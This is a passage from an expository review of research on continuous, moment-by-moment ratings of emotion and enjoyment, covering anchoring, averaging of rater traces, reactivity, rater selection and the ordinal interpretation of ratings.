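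Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan used Mariooryad and Busso's method to align the traces in time, then averaged them into a single fused trace. To correct it, they picked out the stretches where it hardly moved, had people judge which of two such stretches looked more like a third, and moved each stretch up or down to fit the answers. The table shows how closely the fused trace followed the true colour before and after this correction.

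| Video | Measure | Averaged trace | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some constant stretches | correlation | .906 | .967 |
| Some constant stretches | rank correlation | .946 | .939 |
| Always changing | correlation | .969 | .988 |
| Always changing | rank correlation | .969 | .987 |

In the first video, the repair raised the correlation from .906 to .967, which cut the unexplained variation from about 18% to about 6.5%. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the moments, fell slightly. The averaged trace already had the order nearly right, so in that video the comparisons mainly corrected the heights.

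The averaged trace was worse for the video with constant stretches, which fits the finding that people fiddle with the slider when nothing is happening. But that video was also longer and reached its strongest and weakest greens only briefly, so the constant stretches may not be the only reason.

### Why averaging keeps shared errors

How much shared errors matter depends on their size relative to each rater's own errors. Let rater $i$'s rating at time $t$ be

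$$y_{i,t} = z_t + s_t + n_{i,t}$$

where $z$ is the true value, $s$ is the error that all the raters make at that moment, and $n_i$ is the rater's own error. The average of $N$ raters still contains all of $s$. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_n$, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{N}}$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 5 points. One rater is then typically off by 7.1 points, the average of ten raters by 5.2, and the average of a hundred by 5.0, so adding raters beyond the first ten barely reduces the error.

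Anchoring contributes mostly to $s$, because its errors tend to go in the same direction across raters. Everyone starts with the dial at the centre. After a scene that raises everyone's ratings, raters who are slow to move the dial all leave it too low, and those who overshoot all set it too high. If the overshoots come at slightly different moments, a plain average spreads them into a low hump, while aligning the traces in time first combines them into a sharper false peak. Alignment is still worth doing, but it can make a shared overshoot easier to mistake for a real event.

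Differences in how people use the scale are less of a problem than anchoring because they can average out. If one rater gives a middling green 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, their average may be close to the true value.

### The right direction and the wrong number

Even within one session, people often give the same or similar moments different values at different times, while still recording the rises and falls between them. Booth and Narayanan count this drift among the main threats to fused traces. However, their earlier paper, *Fifty Shades of Green* (2020), presents evidence that each rater's distortion of a known signal resembles a monotonic function, which may stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the order. If that function were fixed, a rater would give the same signal value the same rating every time. For drift to occur, the function has to change during the session, or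 the rating has to depend on where the slider was before.

Because they trust the direction of a trace more than its height, Booth and Narayanan measure agreement by direction alone. Their signed differential agreement compares two traces one step at a time:

$$\text{SDA} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}\delta_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored ratings, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if both traces moved in the same direction at step $t$ or both stayed still, and −1 otherwise. A score of 1 means the traces agreed at every step, and 0 means they agreed at half of the steps.

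This measure ignores drift completely, so it sometimes overstates agreement. Suppose one rater's trace is 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and another's is 7, 8, 5, 6, 3. Both go up, down, up and down, so their signed differential agreement is a perfect 1. But the first rater ends well above where they began and the second well below, so they disagree about whether the film got better, and the ordinary correlation between their traces is −.35.

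The evidence that people get the direction right is also weaker than it first appears, at least for short intervals. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) had ten university researchers and students and ten paid online workers follow the brightness of a green screen, then the pitch of a tone, for a minute each. Raters turned a mouse wheel on an unbounded scale and could see their whole trace as they drew it. The table gives their average agreement with the true signal, converted to the share of steps on which the directions matched.

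| Task | Researchers and students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55% | 35% |
| Pitch | 60% | 33% |

The online workers were the best ten of the 25 whom Barthet and colleagues recruited. Most of the trained group's traces still followed the overall shape of the signal fairly closely. A trace can do this and still miss changes from moment to moment, because a two-second delay makes it move the wrong way around every turning point, and scrolling in short bursts leaves it flat between bursts while the brightness keeps changing. Raters seem able to report the direction of a change over several seconds, but not from one instant to the next.

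Whether leaving the dial still is a mistake also depends on what is being rated. Pinitas cut traces into three-second windows and labelled each one up, down or no change, counting any movement smaller than 5% of the rater's own range as no change. Among the 20 people who tracked colour and pitch, those whose labels changed more often agreed more with the majority, with slopes of 0.63 for colour and 0.57 for pitch. Among the five people who rated engagement with video games, the relationship was reversed, with a slope of about −0.98. Pinitas concludes that active raters catch real changes in a plain signal but follow their own criteria when rating engagement.

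The sign flip may simply reflect how often raters move in each task. If most raters hold still in most windows of a game video, "no change" is the majority label, and anyone who moves disagrees with it. In a colour task, the screen keeps changing, so the majority moves too. Pinitas used the same processing for both tasks to rule out an artefact, but the same processing can favour stillness in one task and movement in the other. The result is worth following up, but it is tentative because there were only five raters and some of their differences may be personal habits.

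### The case for reading ratings as an order

Yannakakis and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue more broadly that emotions are ordinal by nature, meaning that people can reliably say which of two moments was happier but not by how much. They also argue that researchers should treat a trace as a record of rises and falls. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) starts from the similar view that people struggle to map their feelings consistently onto a fixed scale.

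Some of the evidence comes from FeelTrace, a program in which raters move a cursor around a grid of valence and arousal. When each recording showed one steady emotion, raters agreed almost perfectly on its average rating. When the emotion changed a lot within a recording, agreement on how it changed over time was only .53 for valence and .69 for arousal, both below the usual minimum of .7. In a later collection of conversations, the researchers compared how well raters agreed on three features of each trace.

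| Quality | Average level | Size of rises | Size of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .92 | .49 | .45 |
| Arousal | .73 | .53 | .55 |
| Intensity of emotion | .74 | .74 | .68 |

Yannakakis and colleagues take these figures as a warning against reading numerical values from a changing trace, but the figures don't show that changes are more trustworthy than levels. Raters agreed far more on how pleasant a whole recording was than on how much the pleasantness rose and fell. The ordinal interpretation depends on raters agreeing about whether pleasantness rose or fell, which the table doesn't report.

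Better evidence comes from pairwise comparison, in which people judge which of two excerpts has more of some quality. In experiments on the intensity of emotion, people said which was stronger and roughly by how much. Scales built from these answers had reliabilities of .94 to .98, compared with .82 to .87 for direct numerical ratings. The comparison scales also passed tests for equal units, so the distances between points on them had a consistent meaning. Yannakakis and colleagues conclude that, at least for intensity, the difficulty is in turning an experience into a number, not in the experience itself. This supports collecting comparisons, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that emotions have only an order.

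Researchers have tested the idea on continuous ratings with two tools. In AffectRank, raters choose among eight options for a rise or fall in arousal, valence or both. On two sets of videos, they agreed with each other more than FeelTrace raters did, even when the researchers converted the FeelTrace ratings to ordinal data. With RankTrace, the unbounded wheel, people rated their tension while watching recordings of their own play in a horror game. Changes in the rating within each stretch of the trace followed their skin conductance during play more closely than the average rating did. Because skin conductance also responds to novelty, this comparison favours any measure of change. Yannakakis also helped to develop both tools, so a replication by another group would be useful.

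The green videos allow a cleaner test because the true shade is known. Instead of using a slider, Mundnich and colleagues asked online workers which of two shades looked more like a third. For the video with constant stretches, the colour over time reconstructed from these answers had a correlation of .975 with the true colour, against .906 for the averaged slider traces. For the video that never stopped changing, the correlations were .971 and .969, so the comparisons brought no real gain. Individual workers picked the wrong shade 12% of the time in the first video and 18% in the second, but the errors mostly cancelled out over thousands of answers.

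Unlike a slider rating, the rebuilt signal has no fixed zero or unit, so it shows how the shades of green compared with each other but not how green the screen was. Labeling less than four and a half minutes of video also took 47,052 comparisons at two cents each, about $940. Raters can judge a shade of green from a single frame, but a moment from a conversation may mean little without the minute before it.

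Researchers who accept the ordinal argument also have to decide whether anchoring is an error. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* treats the influence of anchors and recent events as part of how people judge, and aims to preserve it. This is reasonable for studying judgement, but it doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants to know whether minute 40 was better than minute 2.

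### Showing people their last rating

If people judge by comparison anyway, giving them a clear reference might improve their ratings. In *For better or for worse* (2023), 178 people rated their emotions in daily life on a phone, using three kinds of scale: an ordinary slider from 0 to 100, the same slider with a marker labelled "Last" at the person's previous rating, and a scale for the change since the previous rating, from −50 (much less) to 50 (much more). The study lasted 12 days with ten prompts a day, and each person used each scale for four days, according to *Visualizing previous ratings improves measurement in ESM / EMA studies*, an article by the team behind m-Path, the phone app used in the study.

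People found the slider with the marker the easiest and most accurate. Its ratings also contained less measurement error, and measures of how much a person's emotions varied were often more stable. In a few cases, these measures were more strongly related to neuroticism and to features of borderline personality, which involve changeable emotions. These stronger relations are some evidence that the improvement was not only anchoring. A marker that merely drew people back towards their last answer would also make ratings steadier and seemingly less noisy, but it would be unlikely to make them better at identifying people whose emotions change a lot. Because the stronger relations appeared in only a few cases, some of the gain in steadiness may still be anchoring.

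m-Path reports that the scale on which people rated only change confused them and gave unreliable ratings that drifted. Drift is to be expected, because the researcher has to add up the changes to recover a level, and the errors add up too. If each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the total after $n$ answers has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{n}$, or about 32 points after four days of ten answers each. Even a small constant bias would eventually do more damage, because it grows in proportion to $n$. The unbounded wheel also records changes, but the rater can look back along the trace and correct it.

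A dial resembles the slider with the marker, since the rater can always see or feel the last rating. But the last rating on a dial is a fraction of a second old, while on the phone it was an hour or more old. The phone also prompted a fresh judgement each time, which a dial's visible position does not. The phone experiment is therefore good evidence for showing the last answer with per-minute ratings, but much weaker evidence about dials.

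Other people's examples can serve as anchors too. In *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021), online workers used a slider to rate how toxic a comment was, how filling a pictured meal looked, or how old a person in a photograph was. Some saw a scale with verbal or numerical labels, and others saw a scale with seven example items already placed along it. With examples, disagreement between workers fell by about 13% for toxicity and for meals, but rose by about 60% for age. People already share a scale for age, in years, and the example faces guided workers less well than the numbers did.

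A second experiment tested showing workers their own earlier placements on the scale. Workers placed 20 items, and the first item appeared again as the tenth and twentieth, with their earlier answers for it hidden. Seeing their other placements made no significant difference to how consistently they rated the repeated item. Among workers who were least consistent on the first repeat, those who could see their placements improved more on the second, for toxicity and meals. But these groups had only 12 to 15 people each, and very inconsistent groups tend to look more consistent when measured again.

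Anchoring does less damage when the anchor is a considered answer or a shared example than when it is just the dial's last position. Over long periods, people may not need much help to use a scale consistently. In the Norwegian study, participants said before and after the 30 days how happy or sad they would feel in situations such as losing their wallet, and the median change was between 0 and 5 points on a 100-point scale. Individuals could still have moved in opposite directions, and these were unhurried answers about imagined events. But if people keep a fairly steady idea of the scale for a month, drift within a single session is probably due more to the speed of the task and the lack of a fixed reference than to a lasting change in how they understand the scale.

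A researcher could give raters a fixed reference point by playing a few short clips with agreed ratings before the film, and again halfway through a long one. The difference between a rater's two ratings of the same clip would also measure the drift directly. The agreed ratings would have to be accurate, because an error in one would shift everyone's dial the same way, and averaging across raters would not remove it.

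## Whether rating changes the experience (reactivity)

Reactivity, a change in the experience caused by rating it, is harder to detect than lag or anchoring. It can't be seen in the rating trace alone, and people who watch without rating produce no trace for comparison.

### Three ways to interfere

Rating takes attention away from the event, so a viewer choosing between 60 and 70 may miss a joke. In 2016 Brielmann and Pelli reported that a cognitive task selectively impairs the experience of beauty, though turning a dial is probably easier than most laboratory tasks. How distracting rating is presumably also depends on the device, since Fayn and colleagues' participants found a mouse harder to use than throttles.

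Rating also makes people inspect their feelings, which could strengthen or weaken those feelings. Hutcherson, Goldin and colleagues (2005), in *Attention and emotion*, set out the evidence for both. People who focus on themselves tend to report more intense arousal. But thinking about the causes of a feeling can disrupt it, and people who distinguish their feelings finely may be better at controlling the bad ones. People may also use different parts of the brain to notice feelings than to generate them, so that noticing a feeling doesn't change it.

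Researchers could separate the effect of divided attention from the effect of inspecting one's feelings by showing the same film to three groups. One group uses a dial to rate how they feel, another uses the same dial to track how bright the picture is, and the third only watches. If the brightness group enjoys the film less than the group that only watches, the dial is taking attention away from the film. Any difference between the two dial groups comes from inspecting feelings.

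Finally, rating commits people to an answer. Someone who has held the dial at 80 for ten minutes may call the film very good afterwards, when they would have given it a 60 from memory alone. This can happen even if rating didn't change how they felt during the film. To test for this, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what people say, such as heart rate or skin conductance during the film. If people who rate and people who only watch have the same bodily responses but give different verdicts afterwards, commitment is a likely explanation.

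People can also judge an experience while it is happening without using a dial. In a second study by Fredrickson and Kahneman, 96 people watched film clips and then ranked them by how much pleasantness or unpleasantness each had contributed. Some ranked the clips from memory, while others knew about the task in advance and evaluated the clips as they watched. People tend to neglect a clip's length in such judgements, and those who ranked from memory neglected it even more. Planning to judge an experience can therefore affect the judgement, even if the experience itself stays the same.

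All these tests need a group that has the same experience without rating it, and many studies have none. Muth, Raab and Carbon (2015), in *The stream of experience when watching artistic movies*, had 60 people watch a seven-minute film of drawings in which recognisable shapes appear and dissolve. Everyone watched it twice, using a slider to rate a different quality each time, such as liking or how definite the picture looked. Interest began to rise about 1.5 seconds before the moments when a shape suddenly became clear. But rating how definite a picture looks probably makes people search it for shapes more actively than ordinary gallery visitors do, and without a group that watched but didn't rate, nobody can tell how much this affected the results.

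### Short clips with and without a dial

In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019), 50 people watched 30 clips of 30 seconds each, half landscapes and half dance performances. Twenty-five of them turned a dial throughout each clip to show how much they were enjoying it at that moment, then rated the intensity of the whole experience. The other 25 only watched before giving the overall rating. After a break of about 15 minutes, everyone watched the clips again, and both groups used the dial.

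The rating group gave slightly lower overall ratings, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval roughly 0 to 8, p = .064). Isik and Vessel conclude that continuous rating did not influence the overall ratings. A result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence of no effect. But the gap was no smaller in the second session, when both groups used the dial, so it may come from differences in taste or scale use between the two groups of 25 people.

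The two sessions also test whether turning a dial commits people to a judgement. If it does, the rating group should have repeated their overall ratings more consistently than the watchers. On a measure where 1 means identical ratings in both sessions, the rating group scored .66 for dance and .70 for landscapes, and the watchers scored .72 and .73. These scores show no sign of commitment, but the test is weak because the watchers had also given an overall rating in the first session that they could repeat in the second.

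In the rating group, people's traces of the same clip in the two sessions correlated at .65 on average for dance and .69 for landscapes. The correlations varied a lot from person to person, and people whose traces changed most between sessions also changed their overall ratings most.

People also differed in how much they moved the dial. Isik and Vessel measured how much each person's rating changed from one stored value to the next. A clustering program then sorted the 50 people into 12 fast responders, who adjusted the dial often, and 38 slower ones, who seemed to take in a longer stretch before changing their rating. Participants kept their styles across sessions and both kinds of clip. The person also mattered more than the clip. In the model, 35 of the 50 people could be distinguished from the average, but only 8 of the 30 clips could. The data don't show whether fast responders' enjoyment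 changes faster or whether they are just more able or willing to report changes.

These differences matter for reactivity because fast responders make many more decisions and movements. If rating lowered fast responders' enjoyment by 12 points and did not affect anyone else's, the group's average would fall by only about 3 points. Because the watchers used the dial in the second session, researchers could identify the fast responders in both groups and compare them directly, but 12 people are too few for a clear answer.

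One result suggests that rating affected people's judgements. Isik and Vessel measured how much people shared the same taste by correlating each person's overall ratings with the average of everyone else's.

| Group and type of clip | Agreement in first session | Agreement in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Rating group, dance | .43 | .31 |
| Rating group, landscapes | .44 | .39 |
| Watchers, dance | .40 | .42 |
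| Watchers, landscapes | .50 | .54 |

Agreement fell in the rating group but not among the watchers, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = .006). Isik and Vessel suggest that people who judged the clips both moment by moment and overall, and did so twice, reflected more and formed more personal opinions, but the researchers consider it too early to conclude this. Boredom could also explain the drop. The rating group used the dial for 60 clips and the watchers for only 30, and bored people rate more randomly.

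### Amusing and sad films in a scanner

Hutcherson and colleagues tested whether rating changed people's brain activity as well as their reported feelings. Twenty-eight women aged 18 to 21 lay in a scanner and watched nine two-minute clips: two comedy routines, two sad scenes from *The Champ* and *Stepmom*, and five neutral clips, such as a cooking demonstration. Half the women rated their feelings during the clips with a dial that ran from extreme sadness to extreme amusement, while the other half just watched. Everyone then saw the clips again and used the dial to rate how they had felt the first time.

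The second viewing also produced rating traces from participants who had only watched the first time, but these traces relied on memory. Among the women who rated both times, the remembered traces correlated at .86 with the originals, which Hutcherson and colleagues take as a sign that such memories can be quite accurate. However, the women may have stuck to their first ratings by repeating their earlier dial movements, which would also produce a high correlation.

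Raters and watchers remembered almost the same amount of sadness, 2.6 and 2.5 points from neutral. For amusement, the raters averaged 2.5 and the watchers 3.4. The raters' average was about a quarter lower, but the difference was not significant. The reported figures imply a confidence interval from about 2.3 points less to 0.5 points more, so the experiment is consistent with both no loss of amusement and a very large one.

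The brain scans give better evidence that rating does little harm. Rating made no significant difference to the response in regions that were active when women only watched the films. These included the amygdala, an area involved in emotion that responded to the sad films. Rating did add activity in other regions, including the anterior cingulate and the insula during the amusing films. These regions respond when people attend to their own bodies, but also when they coordinate the parts of a complicated task. The extra activity could therefore come from inspecting feelings or from switching between the film and the dial. Much of it also appeared when the women who had first only watched used the dial during a second viewing of the amusing films, so it was not just a difference between the two groups.

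An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Subjective rating of emotionally salient stimuli modulates neural activity* (2003), Taylor and colleagues scanned ten people who rated the pleasantness of pictures in some scans and only looked at them in others. According to Hutcherson and colleagues, rating weakened the response in a region that reached into the amygdala and insula, and reduced the sadness people reported.

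Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that rating disturbs the response to a film less than the response to a still picture, because the story keeps viewers engaged and makes it easier for them to know what they feel. They also point out that Taylor's participants may have been judging the pictures instead of their own feelings. Both explanations are plausible, but with samples of 10 and 28, the disagreement could also be due to chance.

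### Pain and music

Rating pain as it happens seems to affect how people evaluate it afterward. In the second experiment of *Combining Experiences Over Time*, which used mechanical pressure, Ariely found that rating during the pain had "a moderating impact". This may mean that rating made the later evaluations less extreme, or that it changed how much they depended on the way the pain changed over time. The evaluations depended mostly on how intense the pain was at the end and whether it had been rising or falling during the second half.

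*On the making of an experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) reports two experiments in which the way people combined the ups and downs of an experience into one evaluation depended on whether they saw it as one continuous whole or as several parts. Rating might change an evaluation by dividing the experience into parts, and a prompt every 60 seconds might do this more than a dial. If so, results from people who rated throughout may not apply to people who didn't. All the colonoscopy patients in the 2003 trial gave ratings during the procedure, so the trial doesn't show how patients would have remembered it without being prompted.

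Rating does not seem to prevent strong responses to music. In *An Empirical Method for Measuring the Aesthetic Experience to Music* (Madsen, Brittin and Capperella-Sheldon, 1993), listeners turned a dial during an excerpt. All reported at least one aesthetic experience and thought their dial movements roughly matched it. The peaks lasted 15 seconds or less, came after a period of concentrated attention, and were usually followed by an afterglow of 15 seconds to several minutes. But everyone was turning a dial, so the peaks might have been stronger or more frequent without it. In 2001 Madsen and Coggiola studied whether turning the dial changes what musicians and non-musicians attend to and how they respond to the music. Isik and Vessel cite this experiment and the brain scans by Hutcherson's group as part of an inconclusive body of evidence.

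### What the null results can rule out

Most of these experiments compare two small groups, and small groups can reveal only large differences. With $n$ people in each group and the usual 5% threshold, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is measured in standard deviations. For Isik and Vessel's groups of 25, this is about 0.8. An effect of that size would put the average person in one group above 79% of the other group. For Hutcherson's groups of 14, the figure is about 1.1. To detect a small effect of 0.2, researchers would need about 390 people in each group.

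These experiments can therefore rule out a large loss of enjoyment from rating a film. Isik and Vessel's interval extends to a loss of about 8 points out of 100, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the experiments could easily miss a small loss, and it would affect every rater in the same direction, so averaging more traces would not remove it.

An unchanged overall rating also doesn't prove that moment-to-moment feelings were unchanged. Suppose a five-minute film has one very funny minute, and a viewer who only watches would feel 4, 4, 9, 4 and 4 in successive minutes. A viewer using the dial laughs less at the joke but thinks harder about the rest, and feels 5 throughout. Both average 5. If they base their overall ratings on the average, their ratings will match and suggest no reactivity, even though the funny minute doesn't show in the rater's trace.

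Isik and Vessel found that people agreed more about landscapes than about dance while they were watching, but not in their overall ratings, so moment-to-moment and overall ratings can give different results. Hutcherson and colleagues' main analysis treated each two-minute clip as a single block, so it would have missed a difference in the timing or spread of a response within the clip. They suggest using continuous rating to look for the particular times when attending to a feeling does change it.

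Researchers could track how feelings change during a film in people who do not rate continuously by stopping the film once for each viewer, at a random point, and asking for one rating. No viewer would have rated anything before the film stopped. With 300 viewers and ten possible stopping points, each point would have 30 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average at each point would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. This is precise enough to show whether a funny minute in the film is missing from the continuous raters' traces.

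### Questionnaires several times a day

Studies that ask people about their mood several times a day are often larger, and most find little reactivity. But each phone prompt takes a minute, and the next comes an hour or more later, so the prompts barely compete with events for people's attention. These studies are better evidence about the effects of people repeatedly inspecting their feelings than about the effects of divided attention.

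De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, prompted 90 students ten times a day for a week. One group of 30 rated only positive emotions such as "cheerful", another rated only negative ones such as "anxious", and a control group rated inner states with little emotion, such as itching, thirst or a dry throat. None of the three sets of ratings changed significantly over the week. Scores for depressive symptoms changed during the study, but they did so in all three groups. Without the control group, researchers might have attributed that change to reporting emotions. In an experiment on film, a group that used the dial to rate brightness would serve as the same kind of control.

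*Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) compared students who received three prompts a day with students who received nine. With 313 people, the study could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, far smaller than the dial experiments could detect. Mood showed no trend during the week in either group, but people became surer of what they felt, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Nine prompts a day had no clearly greater effect than three. Since everyone received prompts, the increase in certainty may have come from getting used to the questions.

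Ottenstein and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which found no reactivity in reports of pain, stress or negative mood. A few found increases in alcohol use or in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among teenagers. In one study, happiness rose among people low in depression or neuroticism who were prompted frequently, and among people high in either who were prompted infrequently.

People's answers can change even when their feelings don't. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, distinguish reactivity in the feeling from reactivity in the report, and note that most studies can't separate them without an objective measure. In several studies, people's early answers were higher than their later ones for no apparent reason. Among 706 American adults, the time taken to answer fell by 32% over a week, and in another study the share of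 extremely fast answers, a sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8%. Intense events can also change how people use the scale. After childbirth, for example, someone may give a lower number to a pain that once seemed severe. Similarly, a viewer with a dial might rate a scare 80 before a very frightening scene and an equal scare only 60 afterwards.

### Showing people the line

Ratings can also affect other people who see them, such as viewers of the live graphs that broadcasters put under election debates. Australians and Britons call the moving line "the worm". Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, tested the worm's influence on 150 students who watched the last British election debate of 2010 live in two lecture theatres.

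Davis moved the line on the students' screens by pressing keys in an office, and a program turned these movements into two biased versions. The students believed the line showed the average response of undecided voters. In one theatre, it rose more steeply and fell less steeply whenever Gordon Brown, the prime minister, was speaking, and did the opposite for his rivals. In the other, it favoured Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, in the same way. After the debate, the students said who they thought had won, leaving aside their own party preferences.

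| Perceived winner | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Nick Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The line also affected which leader the students wanted as prime minister, even among those who had named a preference before the debate. Only 13% said they were sure someone had manipulated it, and the results were the same when Davis and colleagues analysed only the students who had suspected nothing. Students who disagreed with the line were swayed too. The experiment could not show whether the effect would have lasted until election day, because the researchers had to explain the deception straight afterwards.

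The gap between the two theatres is very large, but some of it could have come from laughter or groans that swayed a whole room, since each group of 75 sat together. A statistical test that treats each group as 75 separate judgements therefore overstates the certainty. Many small groups would have been better than two large ones. The experiment also had no group that watched without a line. The next day, the researchers asked 61 other students who had seen the debate who had won. Their answers were much more evenly divided, but they had watched it elsewhere and may have heard a day of commentary.

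Davis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that make the basic effect more believable. In one, people watched clips from the German version of *Pop Idol* with a fake line of audience reactions. A negative line lowered their ratings and enjoyment of the performance, but a positive line did not raise them compared with a neutral one.

In the other, groups of 15 to 20 people watched parts of a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Each person turned a dial and saw a line they believed was the group's average. The researchers had programmed the line in advance, and people judged that the candidate it favoured performed better. If their dials followed the line as their verdicts did, their traces would have become more alike for reasons unrelated to the candidates. A real group that can see its own average has the same problem, because a few quick raters could move the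 line early and influence the others. Close agreement between their traces would then be poor evidence that they had formed the same opinion independently.

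## Combining and correcting traces

### How much of a single rating is error

Having people rate a film twice gives only a rough idea of the measurement error in their ratings, because they already know the ending the second time. *Chasing consistency* (Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2023) used a game of chance instead. Its 1,398 participants repeatedly picked one of four doors, each hiding a win or loss of 10 to 50 pence, and rated how they felt after every result. They believed the results were random, but the computer gave each person the same sequence of 28 results five times, whichever doors they picked.

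On a scale where 1 means no error, the consistency of ratings from negative to positive was .58 for telling results apart and .34 for telling people apart. These figures imply that the result of the round explains about 48% of the variation in single ratings, and that some people's habit of rating higher than others explains about 18%. The remaining third mixes error with real differences in how people react to the same win. Because the interval for the .58 runs from .42 to .75, that remainder could be from about 22% to 45%.

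Vanhasbroeck and colleagues conclude that at least 16% of the variation is error. They base this on the most consistent measure in the study, how steeply a person's ratings rose with the amount won, which had a consistency of .84. Each estimate of that slope draws on 28 ratings, whose errors partly cancel, so the share of error in a single rating is probably higher. Estimates from studies of mood in daily life range from 10% to 50%.

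Some of the apparent error may be real feeling. After 112 rounds, a win of 20 pence may please people less than it did at the start. Each rating also depended on the one before, with an average weight of .27, even though the mark disappeared from the scale after every answer. Either the mood carried over or people remembered their previous rating.

The participants answered at their own pace, but someone with a dial has to judge while the film is playing, so the error in a trace is presumably larger. Changing the scale may not help much. People found a single line from negative to positive the easiest of the three layouts tested, but their ratings on it were no more consistent than on the other two.

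### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Averaging shrinks raters' independent errors but not the errors they share. Even the independent part can stay large with the numbers of raters that researchers can usually afford. Dong and Zareei (2026), in *An offset–drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation*, worked with podcast conversations that six to eight people had rated with a slider. If $M$ people from a pool of $N$ rate a recording, and $s^2$ is the variance between their ratings at one moment, the variance of their average is

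$$\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{M}$$

Dong and Zareei assume a pool of 25 people. If seven of them give ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average is typically 6.4 points away from the average the whole pool would have given. In the podcast recordings, this uncertainty was about as large as the rises and falls in the average trace, so a modest bump may only reflect which seven people happened to rate the recording.

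Averaging also hides real differences in feeling. If half the audience moves up 30 points at a candidate's remark and the other half moves down 30, the averaged trace stays flat, as it would for an audience that didn't care. Researchers then have to decide whose opinion counts as correct. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a 2026 framework for human labelling, separates two standards. The first counts a rater who departs from the most common label as wrong, even if the rater's explanation makes sense. The second is each rater's own validated interpretation. The second standard is the natural one for ratings of one's own feelings, but a trace comes without explanations, so a researcher can't easily tell a dissenter from someone who has stopped paying attention.

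A common compromise is to give each rater a weight. In *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (2024), researchers combined ratings of a group's mood by weighting each rater $k$ by $r_k$, that rater's average correlation with the others, with negative values set to zero:

$$\bar{y}_t = \frac{\sum_k r_k\, y_{k,t}}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Suppose two raters correlate at .8 with each other and at .2 with a third. If each rater's weight is their average correlation with the other two, the weights are .5, .5 and .2. If the first two rate a moment 70 and the third rates it 40, the plain average is 60 and the weighted average is 65. Weighting limits the effect of a careless rater, but it also reduces the influence of a person who really felt something different. And because shared errors raise correlations, raters who all overshoot together gain weight relative to one who doesn't.

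Researchers can also train a model on the separate traces instead of merging them first. In *Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition*, Shoer and Erzin (2025) trained a network on all the raters' traces at once, with a component that learned how to combine them. The network predicted emotion better on two collections of recordings than methods that merged the traces first. This is a good reason to keep the separate traces, but it is weaker evidence that the raters' disagreements carried useful information, since a learned combination might be better at ignoring bad raters.

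### Selecting raters by direction

In *People make mistakes*, Booth and Narayanan propose using the traces to find when something changed, and asking other people how much of the rated quality each part contains.

The first task is to choose which traces to trust. James (2026), discussing human labelling in general in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that agreement is harder to measure for continuous ratings than for simple categories. Booth and Narayanan use signed differential agreement, a score from −1 to 1 that measures only whether two traces move in the same direction. They give an invented example of two traces that rise and fall together at different heights. For this pair, they report that the usual measures indicate disagreement (−.38 for Kendall's tau, −.50 for Krippendorff's alpha), while people who look at the lines say that they agree.

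Long quiet stretches can inflate signed differential agreement. Suppose two people rate the violence in a one-minute clip, once a second. The first person's trace jumps up at second 20 and back down at second 30, and the second person's does the same at 40 and 50. They disagree completely about when the violence happened, and the ordinary correlation between their traces is −.2. But the directions of their traces match on 55 of the 59 steps, mostly because neither trace is changing, so their signed differential agreement is .86.

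Booth and Narayanan first line up each pair of traces in time, allowing shifts of up to five seconds, and calculate the agreement between them. A clustering program then splits the raters into two groups, and the researchers keep the group whose members agree more. In one clip from *The Hustle*, that left only three of the ten raters, although the stated aim is to recover the majority view. Because the program always splits the raters in two, the method drops at least one even when all ten agree.

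Researchers could discard fewer traces if they tested raters beforehand. Barthet and colleagues used a short test with colours and tones to predict, with 80% accuracy, whether someone would rate game videos reliably. They tried it on only 20 people, so the 80% is a rough figure.

### From traces to comparisons and back

After choosing the raters, Booth and Narayanan cut each trace into rising, falling and flat stretches. A program fits a line made of straight pieces to the trace, and every second piece must be level. To estimate how many pieces the line needs, a person counts the trace's peaks, valleys, plateaus and slopes. If the count is 15, the program tries every number from 12 to 18 and chooses one for which the line matches the directions of the original trace well.

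Each rater then has one vote per second: +1 if their line is rising, −1 if it is falling and 0 if it is flat. The most common vote wins. Where 0 wins for a while, the researchers use that part of the film as an excerpt whose level stayed about the same.

Other people then compare the excerpts two at a time and say which has less of the quality. This is easier than giving a number. Booth and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of silly faces, since few people have a scale for rating silliness.

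A program turns the answers into a value $z$ for each excerpt. It was built for triplets, questions of the form "is $i$ more like $j$ or more like $k$?", so the researchers add an imaginary excerpt $r$ that has less of the quality than any real one. If someone says that excerpt $j$ is less violent than excerpt $k$, then $j$ must be closer to $r$, and the program looks for values that satisfy as many such conditions as possible:

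$$|z_r - z_j| < |z_r - z_k|$$

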